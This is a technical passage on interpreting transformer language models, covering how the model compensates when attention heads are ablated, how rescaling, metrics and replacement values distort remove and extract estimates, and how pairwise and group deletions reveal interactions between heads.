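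Only part of the recovery in this circuit comes from backup name movers taking over the copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) deleted the three name movers and compared every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. Two heads that normally write against the correct name, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the recovery. These heads push down a name that earlier components already predict, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are off. They are closer to the eraser e than to the backup head b.

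Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that some of the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when no heads have been deleted. They suggest that several heads respond to the same signal that a name needs copying. The first head to act may also write a second signal that the name has been copied, which keeps later heads from copying it again. Deleting that first head would remove both its output and this second signal.

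Rushing and Nanda tested part of this idea by giving the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backup heads then began to copy names. This supports the idea of a shared signal, but because the test amounts to deleting everything between the two groups of heads, it does not identify what normally stops the backup heads from copying names.

### How much of the loss the model makes up

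To measure compensation, one can compare a head's direct effect with the total effect of deleting it. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a linear metric in a model without MLPs or rescaling, self-repair equals the stored extract estimate minus the remove estimate. For head a above, that is 4 − 1 = 3.

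*The Hydra Effect* measured compensation for whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. The experiment replaced a layer's output at the last token with its output on another prompt, and recorded the logit of the model's original top answer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of this replacement was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because it includes any damage to later layers.

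Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. For layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how strongly later layers responded. The relationship was much weaker in the earliest and latest layers. Early layers have little direct effect to replace, and the last layers have few components after them.

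Replacing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore deleted single heads on ordinary text, replacing each head's write with one from unrelated text. They used up to a million tokens from the Pythia models' training data. For each head, they measured self-repair mainly on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest, so that they could focus on cases in which it was doing something. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, including heads in Llama-7B and GPT-2 medium.

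The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the head's direct effect, so deleting the head improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the result of deleting the head. Multiplying a remove estimate by a standard repair factor therefore cannot correct for the repair.

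If the model only partly repairs the loss of a head, removing that head still has a measurable effect. Rushing and Nanda argue that a search for the main components of a circuit can usually tolerate partial repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest. The risk is greater for borderline components, where a search based on removal may drop the wrong head if the model repairs the loss of one more fully than the loss of another.

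### Where the compensation comes from

Measured self-repair includes more than another component taking over the missing job. In the examples that *The Hydra Effect* gives, deleting one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLPs also suppressed the model's top answer less than before. Changes in later attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when the deleted layer was early in the network. When layer 23 was deleted, almost all the compensation came from MLPs that had less to suppress.

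Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most for a deleted head usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the deletion. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the largest response from a single neuron amounted to at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved change with the prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

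Some of the compensation needs no later head or neuron at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. This final step is called LayerNorm in some models and RMSNorm in others. A head's write often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so deleting it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller scale, S′, which enlarges what the remaining components contribute. If nothing else responds, the change in the right token's logit is

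change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and deleting the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although no other component changed its output. If the head contributed only 0.1, deleting it would raise the logit by about 0.1, and the head would look harmful.

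Rushing and Nanda observed such rises in Pythia-160M after setting writes to zero in the last layer, where no later component could have compensated. Replacing the write of another head in that layer shortened the residual stream on 100% of the selected tokens when the replacement was zero, 98.75% when it was the head's average write, and 90.66% when it was the head's write on other text.

Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of rescaling at around 30%, but they describe this figure in some places as a share of the self-repair and in others as a share of the head's direct effect. These can be very different: if self-repair restores half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair. The calculation they describe divides by the direct effect. It uses only the tokens on which the head contributed most and limits each token's share to between 0% and 100%. They treat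 the result as a rough indication that rescaling matters.

The importance of rescaling also depends on the metric. For a logit difference, the first term of the formula uses the difference between the two logits instead of the logit itself. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for name completion, so a ratio of 1.02 adds back only about 0.07. Rescaling should therefore hide less of a head's effect on a logit difference than on a single large logit.

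### Corrections between layers in newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released by 2023. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output. This happened in the intact models on nearly all tokens, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

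This matters for removal because so many published results about heads come from GPT-2 small. In a model with these corrections, deleting a layer also removes the need for the correction, as with the erasing heads in the previous section. Researchers comparing direct and total effects would count this as self-repair.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether each correction depends on the layer before it. They changed how much of one layer's output reached the next layer and measured the direction of the next layer's response. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the cosine similarity positive, meaning the next layer wrote partly in the missing direction. This was clearest in the early layers.

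If the next layer only erased the earlier output, it would write nothing in that direction once that output was removed. A positive value therefore suggests something closer to a backup, but does not prove that the layer started a new computation. Its response changed almost linearly as the earlier output grew or shrank, so it may always push slightly in the same direction, with its erasure normally outweighing that push. Removing the earlier output would then only reveal the push.

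These results concern whole layers, and in the paper the MLPs do most of the correction. The outputs of different attention layers tended to point in similar directions. The study therefore does not show that attention heads in newer models back one another up more than those in GPT-2 do. It does give a reason to measure how MLPs respond before attributing a small remove estimate to a backup head.

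### Is compensation an artefact of deletion?

A transformer never runs with a head missing during training or normal use. Deleting a head can create a residual stream that no text would produce, and later components may respond to it in ways unrelated to their usual work. On this view, compensation is partly or wholly a product of the experiment, and a small remove estimate is weak evidence of how the intact model works.

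Rescaling is good evidence for this objection. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were deliberately repairing themselves, then found that part of the effect came from the arithmetic of normalisation. They suggest that other cases may have equally uninteresting causes. Patrawala and colleagues give a similar warning about the positive response they saw when they removed a layer's output entirely.

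It is also unclear why a model would learn to replace missing parts. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which rewards spare capacity. *The Hydra Effect* found strong compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. The paper speculates that training may sometimes break components, which would reward robustness in the same way, but does not test this.

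Other evidence suggests that not all compensation is an artefact. Compensation also appears when researchers replace a head's write with one from real text, which disturbs the length of the stream less than replacing it with zero. The response can also be specific, as when one later attention layer's contribution grows while the others barely change, whereas general disruption would be more likely to affect many layers. Most importantly, some of the mechanisms operate without any deletion. Backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, and neighbouring layers correct each other in intact models.

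Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. They added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. Some heads, such as L21H1 in GPT-2 medium, then contributed less, and the reduction grew with the amount added. One would expect this if a head stops working once its job appears to be done. The intervention is artificial, though, and other heads responded by contributing more.

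Compensation also seems to be selective. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that losing previous-token and induction heads does not seem to trigger self-repair. If any abnormal stream caused later components to compensate, losing these heads should trigger it too. The small model of Singh and colleagues has redundant heads of both kinds, but they are all active in the intact model.

The evidence suggests that much of the compensation is a side effect of processes that run all the time, such as erasure, rescaling and heads that contribute less when a job is already done. The recovery after a deletion is real even if the model has no mechanism dedicated to repair. The remove estimate correctly measures the net effect of the deletion, but it is misleading when read as the amount the head contributes in the intact model.

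Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero as the reference value or holding the final scale fixed during the deletion. Holding the scale fixed removes the rescaling effect, but later heads and MLPs still respond to the deletion.

The objection applies even more strongly to extraction, which switches off many more heads and so leaves the stream much further from normal. A high recomputed extract estimate for a suspected backup head could therefore be an artefact. The most convincing check is to find ordinary prompts on which the usual head contributes little and see whether the suspected backup head does the job there with nothing deleted.

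## Differences that do not come from heads interacting

Two heads can have a large gap even if neither reads anything the other writes. The gap combines four scores and is zero only if they add up exactly. The scores can fail to add up because of a metric that is not linear in the writes, the model's final rescaling, an unnatural value in place of the missing writes, or a mismatch between the runs. Any of these can look like redundancy or dependence between heads, but there is a separate check for each.

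### Saturation of the metric

Take two heads that each add 2 to the logit difference between two answers, whatever the other head does. The difference d is 0 with neither head and 4 with both. If the model can give only these two answers, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The same runs then give these estimates for either head:

| Metric | No heads | One head | Both heads | Remove | Extract | Gap |
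|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.57 | −0.46 |

The heads' effects add up in logits, but the heads look like partial duplicates when measured in probability. The curve from logits to probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so raising the logit from 0 to 2 increases the probability far more than raising it from 2 to 4.

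The sign of the gap depends on the logit difference without the heads. If it is −4, the probabilities with zero, one and two heads are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50. Removing a head lowers the probability by 0.38 and extracting it raises the probability by 0.10, so the same two heads appear to depend on each other. Starting from −2 gives no gap, because the rise from 0.12 to 0.50 equals the rise from 0.50 to 0.88.

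Accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. This made additive heads look redundant in the previous section, but it can also make them look dependent on each other. Suppose two heads each add exactly 2 to the logit difference. On a prompt that starts at −1, one head brings the difference to 1 and both bring it to 3, so either head is enough, as in the OR model. On a prompt that starts at −3, one head brings it only to −1 and both bring it to 1, so the model needs both, as in the AND model. The average gap in accuracy may therefore reflect the difficulty of the prompts more than the heads.

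Hard benchmarks cause a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. *Thinking Sparks!* reports a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores on four benchmarks, including problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The intact model scored 66.2 on AMC. Zeroing a small group of heads from its circuits for trivia questions brought all four scores to 0. Those heads alone would almost certainly score 0 on AMC, and so would a model with no heads, so the gap would be 66.2, the whole intact score. But any group of heads gets this result if the model fails without it and the group cannot solve competition problems alone.

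Scores at the limits can also hide disagreement. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a model learns from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Replacing the responsible heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt made the model return to ordinary addition in 100% of answers and follow the new rule in 0%. This confirms that the heads matter, but it is weak evidence that the three replacements are equivalent, because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

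The simplest check is to compute the gap in logit differences as well. If the gap disappears, it came from the metric. The logit difference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so those probabilities are enough to compute it. It has to be computed for each prompt before averaging, because the log of an average is not the average of the logs.

### Rescaling when most writes are missing

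As the previous section described, the final rescaling can hide part of the effect of deleting a head. Extraction usually changes the scale much more than deleting one head does, because it deletes nearly every write. The stream vector becomes shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains has a larger effect on the output.

Suppose the embedding is 3 units long, head a writes 4 units in the direction of the right answer, and the other heads together write 12 units. The three vectors are at right angles to one another. The logit difference is 10 times the stream's component in the answer direction, divided by the stream's length.

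| Heads that write | Length of the stream | Logit difference | With the length frozen at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 5 | 8 | 3.08 |
| all except a | 12.37 | 0 | 0 |
| all | 13 | 3.08 | 3.08 |

The remove estimate for a is 3.08, the extract estimate is 8 and the gap is −4.92. The other heads contribute nothing towards the answer, but the negative gap looks like redundancy. They also look harmful, because removing them raises the score from 3.08 to 8. With the length frozen at its intact value, both estimates for a are 3.08 and the gap is zero.

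One can freeze the final scale without new runs by multiplying each run's logit difference by that run's scale and dividing by the intact model's scale, which gives 8 × 5/13 = 3.08 for head a alone. This is exact apart from bias terms. Subtracting the score with no heads does not correct for the difference in scale, because the run with no heads has another scale. The scale has little effect on accuracy, since dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change their order.

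To measure what the working model would lose without a head, an experimenter should leave the scale free, because the rescaling is part of what the model does. A test for interactions between heads should instead freeze the scale, in all four runs, at the value it has in the intact model on the same prompt.

Models also rescale the stream before each attention layer and each MLP. In the example, a's write makes up 4/13 of the rescaled stream in the intact model and 4/5 of it when a runs alone, so a later component that reads this write receives a signal 2.6 times as strong. Freezing these scales too requires saving one number per position for each rescaling. But later components then receive much weaker inputs than normal, which may itself cause failures. The test is worth running both with and without frozen scales, and a gap that appears in only one version is poor evidence that heads interact.

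### What replaces the missing writes

In GPT-2 small, removing a head replaces only that head's output with zero, while extracting it replaces the outputs of the other 143 heads. If zero is an unnatural value for a head's output, the two estimates can differ for that reason alone.

*Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's write into two parts:

write on prompt x = average over prompts + deviation on x

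Zeroing a head's output removes both its average and its deviation from that average, whereas replacing the output with its mean removes only the deviation. The average is the same for every prompt, but later components may still depend on it. Suppose that ten heads each write a constant 1 in some direction, and that an MLP passes on head a's signal, which adds 2 to the score, only while the total in that direction is at least 8. Zeroing a leaves a total of 9, so the MLP keeps working and the score falls by 2 because the signal is gone. The remove estimate is therefore 2. Zeroing the other nine leaves a total of 1, so the MLP blocks the signal and the extract estimate is 0. The gap is 2, although no head reads another's output. With mean replacement, the total stays at 10, both estimates are 2 and the gap is zero.

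Some evidence suggests that extraction is more sensitive than removal to the choice of replacement values. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) ran keep-only and knockout tests on the same heads, first with means from another language and then with zeros. The knockout results still supported the selected heads when zeros replaced the means, but the keep-only results varied more. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a comparison group labelled "near-zero" had the highest keep-only score in several languages, although knocking it out did much less damage than knocking out the selected circuit. The paper suggests redundancy or the absence of interfering heads as explanations. Part of the keep-only score may also be accuracy the model would have with no heads, because the measure does not subtract that baseline.

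*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares replacement values for circuits made of edges. It normally replaces the signal on a switched-off edge with the one from a corrupted prompt. When it used average signals instead, circuits for completing docstrings, the descriptions inside program code, scored 0 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still worked after the replacement value changed generally kept most of the model. This fits the idea that circuits are more sensitive to the replacement value when more edges are switched off, but does not prove it.

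The replacement value can also change the result of removing a single head. An informal 2026 experiment measured one feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B, a direction in the stream that becomes active when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the same head's write with its average raised the activity by 7%. The largest change with averages came from replacing head 2's write, which raised the activity by 14%, although zeroing that head had made almost no difference. The experiment covers one layer of one model, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

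Replacing a head's output with its mean also has problems. If a head writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never writes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites earlier objections that mean replacement can put the model in an unnatural state, affect its performance unpredictably and remove variation the model depends on. The paper uses means anyway, partly because a stricter test proved much harder to pass.

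The average must also be taken over suitable prompts. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, replacing five "reasoning heads" with averages lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did replacing five heads from the base model's circuit. The main experiment used zeros instead and gave scores of 59.0 and 53.0 for groups of these two kinds. The paper attributes the pilot result to prompts that vary too widely in length, content and stage of reasoning to give a representative average. Alternatively, the two groups may matter equally when their constant parts stay in place. The pilot cannot distinguish between these explanations.

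### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson look for the least damaging replacement for a head's output. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how important the original output was.

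Their method replaces the write with a constant a*, chosen to keep the model's output as close as possible to the intact output:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(output with the write set to a, intact output)

They find the optimal constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on this measure. This includes random replacements, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant. Any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled writes must therefore come from spoofing. The optimal constant reduces spoofing but may not eliminate it, since every constant may mislead later components a little.

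On name completion in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as replacing its output with zeros, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using means. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing came from using zero as the replacement value. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from matched prompts that contain different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zeros, 0.825 for means and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

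The best constant for a head depends on which other heads are off, so fitting the constants separately for removal and extraction would give the two tests different reference values. To measure the gap with optimal constants, a researcher would have to fit one set and use it in all four runs, even though it would not be optimal for each of them. The constants can also encode the answer. If "Mary" is right on every prompt, the best constant will favour "Mary", and the run with no heads will do well.

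### Mismatched interventions

The two estimates can also differ because they test different things. In the extended induction model from earlier, the induction head has a remove estimate of 4. Its extract estimate is 0.5 if the other heads are off at every position. If they are off only at the last token, the previous-token head still writes useful information earlier in the text, and the extract estimate is 4, the same as the remove estimate.

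*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much experimental choices affect published results. It lists six: how finely to divide the model, whether to edit whole components or the connections between them, which replacement value to use, which positions to edit, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same combination of choices.

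Miller and colleagues' main example is the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues, which keeps 87% of the intact logit difference by the original test. That test switched off whole heads, even though the circuit also specified the connections between components. Each head in the circuit could still send its write to any later component, including ones the circuit does not connect it to. When Miller and colleagues kept only the specified edges at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Replacing writes with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and editing every position gave lower scores than distinguishing between positions. The scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

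The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher score. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, while averaging the percentages gives about 540%, because the second prompt alone scores 1,000%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. If removal is calculated one way and extraction the other, the estimates may differ for purely arithmetical reasons.

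The choice of replacement also changes the score the model gets when all its activations are replaced. In a test where Pythia-2.8B had to name one of three sports for an athlete, replacing all activations with means gave about 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because the model received evidence for the wrong sport. An extract estimate subtracts this score, so an estimate that subtracts 33% cannot be compared with one that subtracts 0%.

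Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a unique best circuit, because the intervention partly determines the task. They show this in a small model compiled from a known program, where one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so a circuit tested with zeros has to include the connection. Resampling preserves the information because positions are the same in every prompt, so a circuit tested with resampling can omit the connection. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on two such models, but all three found the right circuits once the searches and the reference circuits were based on the same kind of intervention.

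Later work supports the warning about whole components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each circuit twice, once with only its selected edges and once with every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. An experiment that removes selected edges but extracts whole heads could therefore produce a very large difference from that mismatch alone.

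Leaving parts of the model on in every run also affects how to interpret an extraction. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) tested circuits of features in Pythia-70M with the embedding and the first layer's features left on. For one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence, the circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's. The ratio moved unevenly towards 1 as the circuit grew. The omitted parts may normally reduce the logit difference. Rescaling could also inflate the ratio, which alone cannot distinguish these effects.

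The earlier identity R(A) + E(B) = F(N) − F(no heads), where B contains every head outside A, must hold on every prompt, so checking it can detect many mismatches. In the three-head induction model, R is 3.5 for the previous-token head and E is 1.5 for the other two, which adds up to the full 5. If the removal edits only the last position, R is 0 and the sum is 1.5 instead of 5. This check is useful when separate scripts produce the two estimates, but it cannot detect a mistake that both scripts share.

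### When a gap is evidence of interaction

A gap is good evidence that heads interact if it meets all of these conditions:

1. **The four runs match.** They use the same prompts, metric, set of heads N, positions and reference value, and they treat edges and MLPs in the same way. If the removal fixes the MLPs at their intact outputs and the extraction lets them recompute, the gap includes the MLPs' response in only one of the tests.

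2. **The gap appears in the logit difference with the final scale frozen.** A gap that exists only in probability or accuracy may come from the shape of the metric, and one that disappears when the scale is frozen comes from rescaling.

3. **The scores have room to move in both directions.** None of the four should be at the top or bottom of its range. Makou and colleagues found that zeroing brought their larger models close to chance, which compressed the differences they were trying to measure. Easier or harder prompts, or a metric without limits, may solve this.

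4. **The gap is larger than its sampling error.** The best way to estimate the error is to compute the gap on each prompt and divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts. With accuracies near 50% and a separate set of 200 prompts for each run, the 95% interval would be about 14 percentage points either side of the estimate. Using the same prompts for all four runs usually narrows it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers formal tests of whether a circuit alone matches the full model and whether removing it eliminates the behaviour. Makou and colleagues cite it as evidence that many published circuits fail strict versions of both.

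5. **The gap is larger than for matched random heads.** The controls described earlier match the number of heads and their layers. For a gap, it also makes sense to match the size of the writes, because a longer write changes the scale more. Heads that matter for another task make a stricter control. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs did more damage than ablating matched random components. With one of their two search methods, however, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more on average than ablating the circuits of other tasks.

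6. **The gap survives a second reference value.** It should keep its sign and roughly its size, for example with means as well as resampled writes. Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found only for tokens of a certain frequency helped most with those tokens. With resampling, there was a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. With means, it was not significant in any of them. Gong and colleagues provide an example of a more robust result. They used the before-and-after measurements described earlier to search for backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with four different replacements. Ranking heads by single deletions scored between 0.603 and 0.753.

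A gap that meets these conditions may still arise in the MLPs. If a neuron responds only when two heads have both written to the stream, the heads interact in their effect on the metric, although neither reads the other's write. Repeating the removal and extraction with stored head writes, which keep heads from responding to one another, can separate these cases. Any gap that remains comes from the MLPs, rescaling, the metric or the reference value. If the gap is 3 with both recomputed and stored writes, there is no evidence that changes in the heads' writes produced it. If it is 3 with recomputed writes and 0 with stored ones, it arose because heads wrote something different when others were missing.

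## Tracing the difference to particular heads

A gap that remains after these checks is good evidence that a head interacts with the rest of the model. It doesn't show which other heads are involved, or whether they read its output through their queries, keys or values. Answering those questions takes more runs, and the table gives the number needed for six candidate heads, each in a different layer.

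| Test | What it can show | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete two heads, singly and together | whether those two interact | 4 |
| Delete each head singly, then the whole group | whether any of the six interact | 8 |
| Add the heads one by one, then delete them one by one | what each adds to those already on | 14 |
| Delete every pair | which pairs interact | 22 |
| Block every route between the heads | whether queries, keys or values carry the effect | 46 |
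| Average over every order of adding | one score per head | 64 |

### Deleting two heads at once

To test heads a and b, run the model intact, without a, without b, and without both. Then subtract the two single losses from the joint loss:

excess = R(ab) − R(a) − R(b) = −[F(N) − F(N without a) − F(N without b) + F(N without a and b)]

The bracket is the interaction between a and b while every other head is on, so the excess has the opposite sign. The three invented two-head models from earlier give these losses:

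| | Add | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without a | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Loss without b | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of the single losses | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Loss without both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Excess | 0 | −4 | 4 |

If either head suffices, deleting one doesn't reduce performance but deleting both eliminates it, so the joint loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses. If the model needs both heads, deleting either one already eliminates performance, so the joint loss is smaller than that sum.

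This rule reverses for extraction. In the OR model, extracting either head alone gains 4 and extracting both also gains 4, so redundancy makes the joint gain smaller than the sum of the individual gains. People who think of redundancy as overlap may expect the joint loss to be smaller than the sum too, which gets the rule backwards.

GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups behave as the rule predicts for heads that can replace one another. When Gong and colleagues deleted all eleven together, the name-completion score fell by 1.30 from the intact model's 2.57, but the drops from deleting each head alone added up to only 0.67. For random sets of eleven heads, the drop from deleting them together was roughly the sum of the individual drops.

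### Fifteen pairs in a particle-physics model

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the pairwise test on a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in an accelerator. The model predicts whether a jet came from a top quark or from lighter quarks and gluons. They set the six most important of its 16 particle-attention heads to zero in all 15 possible pairs and measured how much the logit difference between the two classes fell. Removing L0H1 and L0H2 together lowered the logit difference by 0.732, while the drops from removing each head alone added up to 2.244.

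They attribute such a shortfall to redundancy, arguing that when one head is off, the other partly compensates. They also note that the two heads' average outputs are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. But compensation would make the single losses small and the joint loss large, the opposite of what they measured. By the sign rule, a shortfall suggests that the heads depend on each other.

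The sizes of the losses are also evidence against redundancy. The losses from deleting each head alone add up to 2.244, so the larger is at least 1.122, which is more than the loss from deleting both. If the heads were interchangeable and both helped the model, deleting the second could only add to the damage.

The published sums contain enough equations to work out each head's single loss. This reveals a pattern in the four pairs whose heads share a layer:

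| Pair | Single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 and 0.73 | 0.73 |
| L1H0 and L1H3 | 0.74 and 1.50 | 0.74 |
| L1H1 and L1H3 | 0.64 and 1.50 | 0.64 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 0.64 |

In all four pairs, the joint loss matches the smaller single loss to within about 0.001. This would happen if the second deletion in a layer had accidentally undone the first, leaving only one head off. The paper does not mention the match, and such an error is only an inference from the numbers. If there was no error, deleting the more important head makes no difference once the other is off, in all four pairs. Rai and Ganguly delete a head by setting a learned scaling weight to zero, so checking that both weights are zero during the joint run would show which explanation is right. Until that is checked, these four pairs are poor evidence for any interaction.

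The other eleven pairs, whose heads are in different layers, show no such match. Their excesses run from −0.441 to +0.020, and the four most negative all involve L0H1. By the sign rule, the later heads in those four pairs partly depend on L0H1. This fits redundancy less well than it fits Rai and Ganguly's account of the circuit, in which L0H1 is the source of a signal that later heads pass on.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which deletes attention heads and a group of MLP components from medical language models, also interprets a shortfall this way. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 smaller than the expected sum of about 7.6, which the paper calls pronounced redundancy. Under the sign rule, the shortfall suggests dependence instead, unless it arose only because the metric was near its limit.

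### Metrics that mimic an excess

An excess can come from the metric, just as a gap can. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, deleting both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. The joint effect is then twice the sum of the separate effects, although the heads are additive in logits. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, uses KL divergence to measure how far deletions move the output. Deleting the top ten heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of deleting each alone for one type of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others. The paper takes the larger ratios as a sign of dependencies between heads, whereas the sign rule would suggest redundancy. Neither conclusion is safe, because the metric alone could produce these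 ratios.

Counting changed answers creates a similar problem. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies what models answer when an image contradicts their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, deleting 21 heads together changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single deletion was enough. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. The paper treats these figures as rates of redundancy, but heads whose effects simply add up could also produce them. If an answer leads by 3 logits and each head contributes 0.5 to that lead, deleting one head doesn't change the answer, but deleting any seven does. A better test of redundancy would compare how much the lead falls when the heads are deleted together with the sum of the falls when each is deleted alone.

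### From pairs to groups

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,441 runs, so it makes sense to start with a group. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) suggests deleting a group of similar heads together and comparing the change in loss with the sum of the changes from deleting each head alone. For ten heads this takes 12 runs, while testing all the pairs takes 56. If the two figures differ, some of the heads interact. If they agree, there may be no interactions, or the interactions may cancel out.

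The group test can also detect redundancy that pairwise tests miss. Suppose any one of three heads can produce the full effect. Deleting one or two of them doesn't reduce the effect, so all three pairs have an excess of zero. The effect falls only when all three are deleted, which shows that the heads matter.

Heads with different jobs can still substitute for each other. In the name-completion circuit, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* found the strongest redundancy between an induction head and a head that detects repeated tokens (0.226, with no synergy). Grouping heads only by their known roles would have missed this pair.

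### Adding and deleting heads in sequence

Removing or adding heads one at a time shows how each head's contribution depends on the heads already present. Kim and colleagues did this with their syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium, replacing the outputs of heads that were off with averages. To test necessity, they started with the intact model and deleted the circuit's heads one by one, from the latest layer to the earliest. To test sufficiency, they started with the heads off and added the circuit's heads from the earliest layer to the latest. They recorded the logit difference after each step.

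The steps always add up to the total change, but the order determines how they divide it. In the invented three-head model, the previous-token head p and the induction head i together produce 3.5 that neither produces alone:

| Order of adding | Gain from p | Gain from i | Gain from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, i, c | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| i, p, c | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Whichever of p and i is added second gets credit for the shared 3.5. Adding heads from early to late therefore credits the head that reads an earlier head's output, and a head that only prepares information for others appears to do nothing. If two neighbouring heads in the order are swapped, the change in either head's credit measures their interaction, given the heads already on. Here, p gains 3.5 when it is added second instead of first.

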